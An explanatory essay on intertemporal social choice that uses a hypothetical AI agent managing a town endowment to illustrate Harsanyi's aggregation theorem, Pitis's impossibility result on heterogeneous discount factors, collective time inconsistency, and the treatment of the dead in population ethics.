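# How an AI or any other agent should weigh the interests of past, present and future people

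## The decision problem and its terms

Intertemporal social choice is the study of how a group, or an agent acting for a group, should choose between plans that affect different people at different dates. It joins decision theory, which studies how a single agent should choose, to social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's rankings into one. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, give the examples of families deciding how much to save, business partners splitting profits between payouts and investment, and countries living off a sovereign wealth fund. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, considers a newer case, AI systems that serve several generations of people with different attitudes to delay.

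Suppose an AI agent manages a town's endowment and decides each year how much to spend and how much to save. The founder, who died forty years ago, asked in the deed that the money support the public library. Spending helps current residents, while saving helps later ones, many of whom do not exist yet, as long as the agent does not spend the savings before they arrive. Here, a stakeholder is anyone whose interests the decision affects, whether living, dead or not yet born. An aggregation rule turns the interests or preferences of all stakeholders into one ranking of options.

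Human trustees have long faced a version of this problem, because the law can require them to deal impartially with several beneficiaries. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies this precedent to artificial agents with more than one principal (a person on whose behalf an agent acts). But a duty of impartiality does not settle how many dollars for residents in 2060 make up for one dollar less this winter. The agent's yearly choices will imply some rate of exchange even if nobody chose it, and the theory below is largely about which rates are defensible.

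### Who is absent

Most of the endowment's stakeholders are absent when the agent decides, for different reasons. A living resident whom nobody has asked has views that the agent could ask for. Her absence is a sampling problem, which current AI systems already have. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of fitting a language model to human judgments, annotators compare pairs of responses and developers train a scoring function on their choices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this function must generalise from a small set of annotators to a much broader population. More annotators, or better chosen ones, would reduce this problem.

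The agent cannot survey residents who do not exist yet. Barrett and Schmidt observe in *Longtermist political philosophy* that future people differ from most other groups in that they cannot advocate for themselves. The agent can only estimate what they will need, and its own spending on things like housing may affect who they turn out to be.

The founder is a different case again, because she did have preferences and wrote some of them down. What she cannot do is revise the deed, or explain whether "library" covers a room full of computers. (Philosophers also dispute whether she has any interests left for the agent to serve.)

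These differences matter for any model that begins from people's stated preferences. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as a function that takes one input from each of *n* stakeholders and returns an outcome. In the endowment case, living residents can supply their own inputs, the founder's input is a forty-year-old document, and someone else must supply any input for the unborn.

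### Welfare and preference

It is also unclear whether the inputs should measure welfare, which is how well a person's life goes, or preferences, which are what a person wants to happen. An outcome can serve either one without the other. Ruth, an eighty-year-old resident, wants the agent to save for a new library wing that she does not expect to live to use. Her neighbour Owen wants a summer festival that may well bore him.

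*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) draws a finer distinction, between elicited preferences and what they reflect. Elicited preferences are those people express through a particular technique, such as a ballot or a set of pairwise comparisons. They may reflect a person's own welfare or her all-things-considered preferences, which are about overall goodness and include moral considerations. On this view, elicited preferences are information about what matters, and their sum need not track anyone's welfare. In the endowment case, Ruth's ballot already includes her concern for later residents. If the agent counts that ballot in full and then counts the later residents as stakeholders in their own right, it counts them twice.

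### Utility, delay and weights

To weigh one person's gain against another's, the agent needs numbers. Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, derives them from a person's preferences between lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. Suppose Ruth ranks a new wing first, a repaired roof second and no grant last. The wing is assigned a utility of 1 and no grant a utility of 0. If she finds a repaired roof for certain exactly as good as a 70% chance of the wing and a 30% chance of no grant, the roof has a utility of 0.7. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability, so an even chance of wing or roof has an expected utility of 0.85. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, construct the scale in this way and show that,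 if a person's preferences meet four conditions, she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The conditions are that she can compare any two options, that her rankings are not circular, that adding the same chance of some third option to both sides does not reverse a ranking, and that no outcome is so good or bad that even tiny probabilities of it outweigh everything else.

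The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. If we multiplied all of Ruth's utilities by ten and added three, the new numbers would describe the same preferences.

The endowment's outcomes arrive year by year, as a stream. The usual way to value a stream is to multiply each year's utility by a discount factor once for every year of delay and add up the results. Say Ruth's discount factor is 0.9 and Owen's is 0.5, and that a plan to save gives each of them a utility of 2 this year, 2 next year and 14 the year after:

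Ruth: 2 + (0.9 × 2) + (0.81 × 14) = 15.14
Owen: 2 + (0.5 × 2) + (0.25 × 14) = 6.5

A plan to spend instead gives each of them 10, 2 and 2, which comes to 13.42 for Ruth and 11.5 for Owen. They disagree about the plans even though they agree about how good each year would be.

A welfare weight is the number by which the agent multiplies one person's utility before adding it to everyone else's. If Ruth and Owen each get a weight of one half, spending scores 12.46 and saving scores 10.82. Saving scores higher only if Ruth's weight rises above roughly 0.74. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) describes the same arrangement for an AI agent whose principals have their own rewards and discount factors. The paper's agent maximises the plain sum of their utilities, which gives each principal equal weight.

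Ruth's preferences also don't fully determine her welfare. Millner and Heal note that her ranking of possible futures is compatible with two different measures of how well off she is. On a forward-looking measure, her welfare in any year is the discounted value of what still lies ahead. On a lifetime measure, it also includes what she has already enjoyed. Since nothing can change the past, both measures rank her possible futures identically, so the agent can't learn from her choices which is right. But the two can disagree about whether an old resident who has used the library for decades is better off than a newcomer.

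### The Pareto principle and Harsanyi's theorem

The Pareto principle is probably the least controversial constraint on an aggregation rule. Its weaker form requires the aggregate to be indifferent between two options whenever every stakeholder is. If no stakeholder cares which of two banks holds the endowment's cash, for example, the agent should not care either. The stronger form requires the aggregate to prefer an option whenever everyone prefers it, and a common variant requires this whenever somebody prefers it and nobody objects. Pitis works mainly with the weaker form because it allows a rule to oppose a deviant preference. If a sociopath prefers one option and everyone else is indifferent, the aggregate may prefer the other.

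In 1955 John Harsanyi showed how much follows from this when risk enters the picture, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Suppose each stakeholder's preferences satisfy expected utility theory, the aggregate ranking satisfies it too, and the weaker Pareto principle holds. Then the value of any option to the aggregate must take the form

V = c + Σ wᵢVᵢ

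where Vᵢ is the option's expected utility for person *i*, wᵢ is that person's welfare weight, and c is a constant that reflects where the scales put their zeros. So the aggregate is a weighted sum. Any rule that multiplies people's utilities together, or looks only at the worst-off person, breaks one of the assumptions.

A small example, adapted from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, helps explain the result. The agent can make a grant to Ruth, a grant to Owen, both or neither, and each of them cares only about their own. One coin toss gives both grants on heads and neither on tails. Another gives Ruth's grant alone on heads and Owen's alone on tails. Ruth and Owen each have an even chance of a grant under either toss, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good in the aggregate. Because the aggregate satisfies expected utility theory, half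 the value of "both" plus half the value of "neither" must equal half the value of "Ruth alone" plus half the value of "Owen alone". If "neither" has a value of zero, the value of both grants is therefore the value of Ruth's plus the value of Owen's. A similar argument, with lotteries that affect only one of them, shows that each person's contribution to the aggregate is their own utility multiplied by a constant, which is that person's weight.

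Ruth and Owen always fare equally well under the first coin toss and never do under the second. Someone who thinks equality is valuable in itself may therefore prefer the first toss, even though neither Ruth nor Owen has any reason to. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, records this as a principled ground for rejecting the Pareto principle for lotteries.

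The theorem also assumes that everybody uses the same probabilities. If Ruth thinks the river will probably flood the library and Owen thinks it almost certainly won't, they might both favour the same plan for reasons that cannot both be sound. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that under risk, where everyone accepts the same probabilities, society can respect unanimous preferences both before and after the outcome is known, but that under ordinary uncertainty it cannot. They treat this as essentially the same problem as the failure of Harsanyi's theorems to extend to uncertainty. Pitis suggests evaluating everyone's options with one set of probabilities, such as the agent's own. That seems reasonable when the agent knows more than the people it serves, though it then aggregates idealised preferences that they may not recognise. The endowment needs a fix like this more than most cases do,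 because the founder formed her beliefs at least forty years ago and the unborn have not formed any.

Even if every assumption holds, the theorem does not supply the weights. The agent cannot simply choose equal weights without further argument, because the unit of each person's utility scale is arbitrary. If the agent multiplies Ruth's utilities by ten and divides her weight by ten, the ranking of plans stays the same. Equal weights mean something only after the agent has decided how to compare one person's scale with another's. An older objection, from Amartya Sen and John Weymark, is that utilities derived from rankings of lotteries may not measure well-being at all. Greaves replies that "well-being" did not refer to one precise quantity before decision theory, so Harsanyi had no independent measure to get wrong, but her reply does not settle how to compare utilities between people.

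The theorem also takes the list of stakeholders as given. In Greaves's statement of it, the population is finite and fixed. The endowment's list of stakeholders is hard to write down and may not be fixed, because the founder may or may not belong on it and its later members depend partly on what the agent does.

### Requirements on a rule over time

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a single moment of evaluation, but the endowment's agent evaluates its options every year, so it also matters how one year's ranking should relate to the next. Three requirements are easy to confuse here. They are simplest to tell apart through three questions the agent might answer about a festival and the library wing, a larger but later benefit.

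| Question | When the agent answers | The options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2027 | Festival in 2027, or wing in 2028 |
| B | 2027 | Festival in 2028, or wing in 2029 |
| C | 2028 | Festival in 2028, or wing in 2029 |

Dynamic consistency means that a plan an agent ranks best today still ranks best when the agent has to carry out its later steps. A consistent agent that favours the wing in B must also favour it in C, when the time comes to turn down the festival.

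Time invariance means that the agent ranks possible futures the same way whenever it ranks them. If in 2027 the agent prefers a festival at once to a wing a year later (question A), it has the same preference in 2028 (question C).

Stationarity is a condition on rankings made at a single date. Under it, putting the same first outcome before two streams, and so delaying both equally, does not change their ranking. So an agent that meets this condition and favours the wing in A also favours it in B, as long as the town gets the same thing in 2027 either way.

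Any two of these requirements imply the third. If A matches B and B matches C, for example, then A matches C. Halevy (2015) proved this in *Time Consistency* for single dated payments, and Millner and Heal extended it to whole streams. A person with a constant discount factor, like Ruth or Owen above, satisfies all three requirements, which is one reason economists have often failed to distinguish them.

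Some people's choices are stationary or dynamically consistent but not both. Halevy asked first-year students in Vancouver to choose between a payment now and a slightly different one a week later, and then between payments four and five weeks away. He asked the second question again after four weeks. More than half of the students were dynamically consistent, meaning they answered that question the same way both times. Only about three-quarters of those students had made stationary choices, meaning they answered the two original questions the same way, as had about half of the inconsistent students. A constant discount factor is therefore a simplification even for one person.

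The requirements also differ in appeal. Suppose 2028 is the town's centenary, so the agent favours the wing in A and the festival in B and C. The agent violates stationarity and time invariance, but it would not seem confused. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz even finds some intuitive appeal in dynamic consistency but none in stationarity.

History independence means that what happened in the past does not affect how the agent ranks possible futures. The agent ranks this year's options the same way whether or not the fund paid for a festival in each of the last five years. Time invariance implies history independence, as Millner and Heal note, but the reverse does not hold. An agent that gave Ruth's side more weight in 2040 than in 2030, whatever happened in between, would be history-independent but not time-invariant.

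Unrestricted domain requires the aggregation rule to give an answer for every set of individual preferences that could arise. The endowment's rule has to work whether everyone in town shares Ruth's discount factor or half the town shares Owen's. The condition matters because it brings people who discount the future differently into the problem, and the axioms clash once those people are included.

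The remaining term, Markovian reward, comes from reinforcement learning, in which a designer trains an agent by giving it a number, the reward, for each step it takes. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. The agent's reward for funding a festival is Markovian if it depends on this year's balance and the present condition of the town, and non-Markovian if a fifth festival in a row earns less than a first. The classification depends partly on what the state records, since a designer who adds the number of past festivals to the state makes the reward Markovian again. Pitis relies on a device of this kind. Some record of the past seems hard to avoid. In the model of *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, the best strategies need memory whenever the principals discount differently, even if they all receive identical rewards, though a memory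 that only counts is enough.

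## Why one fixed rule cannot serve people who discount the future differently

The simplest rule the endowment's agent could adopt is to give Ruth and Owen equal weights, add up their discounted utilities, and repeat the calculation every year. In any single year, this rule satisfies the Pareto principle and ignores neither of them. But because Ruth's discount factor is 0.9 and Owen's is 0.5, the agent will make plans that it later abandons. Pitis illustrates the problem with one person who keeps putting off work to play, and the numbers are the same if the two motives belong to two stakeholders.

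### Work and play

Each year the agent either plays, by putting on a festival, or works, by paying builders to extend the library. A festival is worth 0.5 to Owen and nothing to Ruth, while a year of building is worth 0.3 to Ruth and nothing to Owen. If the agent played forever, Owen's discounted utility would be 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which approaches 1. If it worked forever, Ruth's would be 0.3 + 0.27 + 0.243 and so on, which approaches 3. Two mixed plans score higher than either:

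| Plan | Owen | Ruth | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to hold a festival this year and build every year after that. This year a festival adds 0.5 to the total and building adds 0.3. Next year, as seen from today, a festival adds 0.25 and building adds 0.27, because Owen discounts by half and Ruth by only a tenth. Building's relative advantage keeps growing after that.

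So the agent plays this year and intends to start building next year. When next year comes, it runs the same calculation with the same weights, and a festival now is again worth 0.5 against 0.3. It plays again and postpones the building by another year. It never starts, and the town ends up with the plan that scored 1.00, the lowest of the four. (A still worse plan exists, since working once and then playing forever scores 0.80.)

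Nobody changed their mind, and nothing unexpected happened. In one person, this would look like ordinary procrastination. With two stakeholders, it also looks unfair, because the agent plays forever, as Owen would choose if it served him alone, and Ruth gets nothing despite having half the weight every year.

The agent could carry out the best plan if it remembered that it had already played, but a Markovian reward rules this out here. The state never changes, so if playing is strictly better this year, it is strictly better every year. Without memory, the agent does best by working forever, for a total of 3.00. That is only 0.20 less than the best plan, so a fixed rule need not do much harm. But Owen never gets a festival, even in the one year when one would raise the total.

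### Pitis's impossibility theorem

Pitis proved in 2023 that no choice of weights or discount factor solves this problem, including a discount factor between 0.5 and 0.9. The theorem assumes that the preferences of each stakeholder, and of the aggregate, satisfy expected utility theory and dynamic consistency. It also assumes the weaker Pareto principle, unrestricted domain, and what Pitis calls sensitivity, meaning that every stakeholder's preferences can make some difference to the aggregate. If there are at least three plans, none of which is just a lottery over the other two, no aggregate ranking meets all these conditions.

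The proof calculates one quantity in two ways. It needs Harsanyi's sum, V = c + Σ wᵢVᵢ, and a recursive equation for the value of a plan. If a person's preferences satisfy expected utility theory and dynamic consistency, the value of a plan to that person is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest:

Vᵢ(a, then P) = Rᵢ(a) + γᵢVᵢ(P)

Here, a is what the agent does this year, P is the plan it follows from next year on, Rᵢ(a) is person *i*'s reward from a, and γᵢ is that person's discount factor. The aggregate has an equation of the same form, with its own reward R and discount factor γ. Pitis's full version lets the discount factors vary with the state and the action, which doesn't affect the argument.

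Suppose the agent takes action *a* this year and then follows one of two plans, P or Q, from next year onwards. Let dᵢ be how much better P is than Q for person *i* once next year arrives. How much better is "*a*, then P" than "*a*, then Q" in the aggregate today?

One way to answer is to start from Harsanyi's sum and apply the recursive equation to each person. The rewards for a are the same on both sides and cancel, as does the constant c. With two people, this leaves

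w₁γ₁d₁ + w₂γ₂d₂

The other way is to start from the aggregate's own recursive equation and then split next year's value into Harsanyi's sum. This gives

w₁γd₁ + w₂γd₂

The two answers must be equal whatever P and Q are. Suppose P and Q are equally good for person 1 but not for person 2. Then d₁ is zero, and dividing what remains by d₂ gives w₂γ₂ = w₂γ. Similarly, plans that differ in value only for person 1 give w₁γ₁ = w₁γ. Sensitivity ensures that neither weight is zero, so γ₁ = γ = γ₂, which means both people and the agent must have the same discount factor.

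Pitis uses lotteries to find the pairs of plans this step needs, and we can do the same with the plans in the table above. In the first pair, the agent can either play once next year and then work, or toss a fair coin next year between playing forever and working forever. Owen gets 0.50 either way, while Ruth gets 2.70 from the first option and an expected 1.50 from the second. The choice affects only Ruth, so γ must be 0.9, as hers is. In the second pair, the lottery instead gives a 10% chance of playing forever and a 90% chance of working forever. Ruth now gets 2.70 either way, while Owen gets 0.50 from the first option and an expected 0.10 from the second, so γ must be 0.5, as his is. The agent has to discount as Ruth does when a choice affects only her and as Owen does when it affects only him, which is impossible with a single discount factor.

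If the agent dropped sensitivity, it could set Owen's weight to zero and adopt Ruth's preferences. If Ruth and Owen had the same discount factor, fixed weights would work. Pitis notes that reinforcement learning researchers have assumed equal discount factors when combining several objectives into one, without justifying the assumption.

The proof also assumes that the weights applied to today's values in the first calculation can be applied to next year's values in the second. None of the axioms mentions history, but Pitis takes preferences to be independent of what came before, which is why Harsanyi's theorem yields one set of weights for every state. If the weights could change with what has happened, the equations would no longer conflict. The view that the weights agreed at the start still bind relies on allowing that change.

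### How much of unrestricted domain the proof needs

Pitis uses unrestricted domain, an axiom about every conceivable set of preferences, at three points. It allows the two stakeholders to rank the three plans in opposite orders, ensures that the lottery that leaves one indifferent does not leave the other indifferent, and lets their discount factors differ. An axiom this broad sounds demanding, and one might object that a real agent only has to serve the people it actually has.

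But the contradiction above came from Ruth's and Owen's preferences alone. The same is true for any number of people. Setting the two calculations equal gives

Σ wᵢ(γᵢ − γ)dᵢ = 0

for every pair of plans P and Q. Suppose that for each person there is some pair, possibly including lotteries, that differs in value for that person and nobody else. In that case the continuation values, meaning the values of what comes after this year, vary independently. Each of these pairs reduces the sum to a single term, so γᵢ = γ for everyone whose weight is not zero. The argument never compares one profile (a list of everybody's preferences) with another, so one profile is enough.

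Narrowing the domain therefore helps only if it removes the difference in discount factors or the independence of the continuation values. Making the problem very short can remove that independence. Suppose the endowment closes after next year, and Ruth and Owen agree about how good each possible final year would be. Then d is the same for both, and the equation holds if the agent uses the weighted average of their discount factors, which is 0.7 with equal weights.

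This no longer holds once we add one more year. Suppose the agent can give up 0.5 units of utility for each resident next year to gain each of them 1 unit the year after. Valued from next year, the trade leaves Owen indifferent, because he discounts the later unit to 0.5, while Ruth gains 0.4. So with two future years to trade off, the difference in discount factors alone produces independent continuation values.

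Excluding very impatient people from the domain would not help either. If Owen's discount factor were 0.89, the same proof would work, but the loss would be much smaller because an agent with fixed weights would mostly reverse its choices between plans that were almost tied. The theorem shows that some conflict exists but not how large it is, and Pitis leaves measuring how much a Markovian rule loses to future work.

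### Earlier results in economics

Economists noticed this problem long before it came up in reinforcement learning. In *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011), Jackson and Yariv trace it to Stephen Marglin (1963) and Martin Feldstein (1964), who noted that it is hard for a planner to derive a single discount rate, constant over time, for a society whose members discount the future differently.

Jackson and Yariv show that the same problem can arise even when people want the same things, unlike Ruth and Owen in the work-and-play example. In their household, Constantine and Patience get the same utility from everything but have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. Offered 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow, the household compares a discounted total of 20 with one of 19.5 and takes the 10. If both options are a day further off, it compares 13 with 13.35 and prefers to wait. Such differences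 may be common even between spouses. Jackson and Yariv cite Martin Browning's estimate, from Canadian data, that the wife of a 65-year-old man has a remaining life expectancy about 50% longer than his, which would give her more reason to save.

The weighted sum always discounts later periods less steeply than earlier ones. If Ruth and Owen enjoyed everything equally, a unit of utility for both would count for 1 today, 0.70 in a year, 0.53 in two years and 0.427 in three. The ratio of each figure to the one before it rises from 0.70 to about 0.76 and then about 0.81, and it keeps rising towards 0.9. This happens because Owen's part of the sum shrinks faster than Ruth's, so hers makes up almost all of the weight on the distant future. Jackson and Yariv prove that this pattern, which they call present bias, occurs whenever everyone has the same utility function for each period's outcome and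 at least two people with different discount factors have positive weights. With discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the weight on utility *t* periods away is 1/(1 + *t*), which is hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of impulsive individuals.

A weighted sum is only one way to combine preferences, and Jackson and Yariv go on to consider any smooth collective utility function. In their model everyone evaluates a single common stream of consumption, using a constant discount factor between 0 and 1 and a smooth, increasing utility function. There are no lotteries, so Harsanyi's theorem plays no part. The collective function must respect unanimity, meaning that it favours one stream over another whenever everybody does. It must also be what Jackson and Yariv call time consistent, which combines two conditions:

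- Putting the same first outcome in front of two streams never changes their ranking.
- The ranking of two streams does not depend on the periods in which they are identical.

A theorem that Tjalling Koopmans published in 1960 implies that, under these two conditions and continuity, the collective function must be a discounted sum with one constant discount factor. Jackson and Yariv prove that this factor must equal some member's discount factor. If no two members share a discount factor, the collective function reproduces that member's preferences. The journal version, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), keeps the conclusion that every Pareto-efficient and non-dictatorial method of combining the utility functions is time-inconsistent.

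The table below, modeled on an example of Jackson and Yariv's, shows how a compromise discount factor can violate unanimity. It compares two revisions to the town's current plan. The first three columns of numbers give the changes in utility, which are the same for everyone, and the last three give the total value of those changes at different discount factors.

| Revision | This year | Next year | Year after | At 0.5 | At 0.7 | At 0.9 |
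| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | +96 | −280 | +200 | +6 | −2 | +6 |
| Y | +69 | −170 | +100 | +9 | −1 | −3 |

Owen and Ruth both want revision X. Owen cares mostly about the gain this year, and Ruth puts a high value on the gain two years later. An agent that uses the average factor of 0.7 gives the loss in the middle more weight relative to the gains than either of them does, so it turns X down. Similar revisions exist for every factor strictly between 0.5 and 0.9, and they are even easier to construct for factors outside that range. The agent can respect unanimity only by using exactly 0.5 or 0.9, which means siding with Owen or with Ruth.

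Voting doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a third resident, Mina, has a discount factor of 0.7. Owen and Ruth would vote to replace the current plan with X, Owen and Mina would vote to replace X with Y, and Mina and Ruth would then vote to replace Y with the current plan. Jackson and Yariv prove that majority rule produces cycles like this whenever at least three voters share a utility function, no majority shares a discount factor, and the streams on offer are unrestricted.

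Stéphane Zuber's work suggests that these results extend to cases where each person can have a separate stream of consumption, rather than everybody sharing one, as they do with a library. In *Can Social Preferences be both Stationary and Paretian?* (2011), he finds that a planner can satisfy both stationarity and the Pareto principle only if everybody has additively separable preferences and the same constant discount rate. The planner must also be a utilitarian, in the sense of adding up discounted utilities. A companion article, *The aggregation of preferences* (2011), shows that if social preferences are Paretian, history-independent and dynamically consistent, individual utilities must be additive and the social welfare function must be a linear combination of them. A common discount rate is necessary only if social preferences must also be stationary.

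The conflict doesn't depend on any one way of setting up the problem. Pitis relies on lotteries but needs only the weaker Pareto principle. Jackson and Yariv don't use lotteries, but they assume unanimity and smooth utility functions. Zuber doesn't assume a common stream.

### Which requirement fails

Zuber's more precise result suggests that stationarity is the condition that requires everyone to have the same discount factor. Millner and Heal argue that economists have confused stationarity with dynamic consistency, making the problem look worse than it is.

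Any two of stationarity, dynamic consistency and time invariance imply the third, so an agent that violates one must violate at least one other. With fixed, equal weights, the work-and-play agent decides today on a festival for this year and building for next year. When next year arrives, it chooses a festival instead. It makes the same choice for the current year in both years, so it satisfies time invariance, but it violates stationarity and dynamic consistency.

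The first condition in Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency is that a common first outcome never changes a ranking. This condition compares two rankings by the same collective function at the same date, so it is a form of stationarity. It constrains the agent's behaviour next year only if the same function still applies then, which is time invariance. Jackson and Yariv's theorem therefore shows that a non-dictatorial aggregate that respects unanimity cannot be stationary. Such an aggregate must lack either dynamic consistency or time invariance, but the theorem does not determine which. Jackson and Yariv come close to this point in a footnote, where they note that their condition resembles the usual idea of sticking to a plan as long as people evaluate streams in the same way in every period.

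Millner and Heal's correction seems right. It matters for the endowment because an agent told that time inconsistency is unavoidable might give up on keeping its plans, when it could give up fixed weights instead. The distinction between time consistency and time invariance also affects how to read laboratory tests of collective choice. The correction doesn't affect Pitis's theorem, because Pitis uses dynamic consistency in the ordinary sense and builds in time invariance separately, through the Markov assumption. Pitis attributes the conflict to that assumption, whereas Jackson and Yariv attribute it to inconsistency.

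Ruth's and Owen's preferences don't settle which requirement the agent should drop, since each person's preferences satisfy all three. Millner and Heal conclude that the choice is normative. They show that a weighted sum of the two utilities is time-invariant exactly when the weights never change, so a dynamically consistent sum needs weights that change. If the discount factors are constant, these weights need to depend only on how many years have passed, not on what happened in them. The agent then gives up time invariance but can keep history independence in the strict sense. In Pitis's model, however, the state does not record the date, so even the number of years passed counts as history.

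The agent could also keep fixed weights and dynamic consistency by applying one discount factor to everybody, much as it might handle disagreements about probability by using one set of probabilities for everyone. Jackson and Yariv point out that the two problems have a similar form, with periods in place of possible states of the world and discount factors in place of probabilities. Pitis, who suggested using one set of probabilities, asks whether there might also be an "objective" time preference, and leaves the question open. The analogy is imperfect, because the agent may know more than Owen about whether the river will flood, but it is less clear what it could know that would make his impatience a mistake. If the agent replaces his discount factor, it may also have to refuse plans that everyone wants, as it did with revision X.

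The table compares these options with the view that the living decide afresh each year and with historical discounting, which Pitis proposes as a compromise. An agent that applies one discount factor to everybody plays every year, as it intended, because 0.5 exceeds 0.3 at every date once Ruth and Owen discount alike. An agent that decides afresh also plays every year, even though it kept intending to build.

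| View | What it gives up | What the agent does in the work-and-play example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One discount factor applies to everybody | Individual time preferences | Plays every year, as planned |
| The weights agreed at the start still bind | History independence, or only time invariance if discount factors are constant | Plays once, then works |
| The living decide afresh, with the same weights each year | Dynamic consistency | Plays every year, despite planning to work |
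| The influence of past preferences fades over time | Part of dynamic consistency and part of history independence | Plays once, then works, if the fading is slow enough |

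## The view that all dates count alike and the past drops out

The endowment's agent can avoid the conflict between Ruth's and Owen's discount factors by using neither. It estimates how good each year would be for each person, adds up these values with the same welfare weights every year, and applies a single discount factor to everybody. Many utilitarians go further and set this factor at 1, so that a unit of utility counts the same whenever it arrives. The agent then has no reason to favour a festival this year over an equally good one in 2060.

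### The case against discounting for time alone

Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from an impartial point of view, when people live cannot affect the value of their happiness. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the economist Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination.

Both claims are about welfare, so the agent can still discount money. A dollar in 2060 may be worth less than a dollar today because today's dollar could earn interest, or because residents in 2060 will be richer and benefit less from it. The agent can also allow for the chance that the town won't exist by then. If that chance is 0.1% a year, each year of delay multiplies expected utility by 0.999. Sidgwick and Ramsey object only to any discount that remains after the agent has accounted for all such factors.

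At 2% a year, that remaining discount makes one death today count for as much as about 20,000 deaths 500 years from now. By the same arithmetic, an official 500 years ago should have been willing to cause 19,000 deaths in our time to prevent one in his own.

The Pareto principle provides a separate argument against discounting. Suppose a clinic could implant a frozen embryo in 2030 or in 2060, and the choice affects only the resulting child, whose lifetime utility would be 50 if born at the earlier date and 51 at the later one. The stronger form of the principle favours 2060, because one person is better off and nobody is worse off. An agent that discounts lifetime utilities by 2% for each year a birth is delayed favours 2030, because it counts the 51 as only about 28. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, point out that strong Pareto rules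 out discounting future generations because the same person could be born at different times in different histories. They add that a weaker version would allow discounting. Someone who discounts on that basis has to hold that the earlier birth can be better even though it is worse for the only person it affects.

### Why past utilities cancel

Suppose the agent evaluates complete histories of the town, including the years that are already over. Let Wₛ be the weighted sum of everyone's utility in year *s*, and let δ be the common discount factor. The value of a history is

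V = W₀ + δW₁ + δ²W₂ + …

In year *t*, the agent has to choose between plans P and Q. The two histories are identical before year *t*, so the terms for those years are equal and disappear when the agent subtracts one total from the other:

V(P) − V(Q) = δᵗ × [(Wₜ(P) − Wₜ(Q)) + δ(Wₜ₊₁(P) − Wₜ₊₁(Q)) + …]

The number in front of the square brackets is positive, so it can't change which plan is better. Everything inside the brackets concerns year *t* or later, and the calculation has the same form whatever year it is. The agent's rankings are therefore dynamically consistent, time-invariant and history-independent. The agent doesn't need to know whether the founder had a happy life or how many festivals Owen has already enjoyed.

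Because the past cancels for any common factor, the algebra does not support a factor of 1 over a factor of 0.95. It relies on the aggregate being a sum, and on the assumption that nothing the agent does now can change anyone's past utility. (Some philosophers reject that assumption, because they think events after a person's death can still be good or bad for her.)

The past can still matter as evidence or through its consequences. Old flood records help the agent decide where to build, and if it ignores the founder's deed, people may become less willing to leave money to the town. An additive rule takes both into account, but only for the sake of the future.

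### The Egyptology objection

Under some aggregation rules, the past does not cancel out. Average utilitarianism ranks histories by the average lifetime utility of everyone who ever lives. Suppose that a hundred people have already died, and that ten others, who have a lifetime utility of 50 each, could add one more person with a lifetime utility of 40 without affecting anyone else.

| Lifetime utility of each of the 100 dead | Average without the new person | Average with the new person | Does the average favour adding the person? |
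| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 13.6 | 13.9 | Yes |
| 60 | 59.1 | 58.9 | No |

The ten living people face the same choice in both rows, but what they should do under the rule depends on how well the dead lived. Derek Parfit, drawing on an argument by Jeff McMahan, objected to this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If average utilitarianism were correct, a couple deciding whether to have children would have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were, but Parfit argued that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to that decision.

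Blackorby and colleagues note that averaging welfare only over the people alive in a given period would recommend painlessly killing anyone whose welfare was below average, as long as this affected nobody else. A defender of averages therefore has to include the dead, so that the rule counts a killing as a loss to the person killed rather than as a reduction in the number of people.

### Independence of the utilities of the dead

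Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, include the dead when comparing options but adopt an axiom called independence of the utilities of the dead. Under this axiom, if some people's lives are over and went the same way under both options, how well they lived cannot affect which option is better. The book chapter *Independence of the Existence of the Dead* (2005) uses a condition under which it cannot matter whether such people existed.

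From this axiom and some more familiar ones, Blackorby and colleagues derive a family of rules that they call critical-level generalized utilitarianism. Each of these rules gives a history the value

V = Σ [g(uᵢ) − g(α)]

Here uᵢ is person *i*'s lifetime utility, and the sum includes everyone who ever lives. A life with zero utility is no better or worse for the person than one without any experiences. The function g is increasing and the same for everybody. If its graph is a straight line, the rule adds up utilities, and if the graph flattens as utility rises, the rule gives priority to people who are badly off. The number α is the critical level, the lifetime utility at which adding a person makes the history neither better nor worse.

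In the example above, adding the eleventh person changes the total by g(40) − g(α). The contribution of the hundred dead cancels because it is the same with or without the new person. If g is a straight line, the change is +20 in both rows of the table with a critical level of 20, and −5 in both with a critical level of 45. The rule doesn't settle whether 40 is good enough, which depends on how we should count people who may never exist, but it does make the welfare of past people, such as the ancient Egyptians, irrelevant to the answer.

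An axiom about the dead can determine the form of the whole rule. The argument is easiest to follow with the version about existence. If birth dates don't matter in themselves, the agent can imagine that any group unaffected by a decision lived a thousand years ago, and the ranking of the options will stay the same. The members of that group would then be dead, so the axiom excludes them. Nobody unaffected by the decision can therefore influence the ranking, whenever they live.

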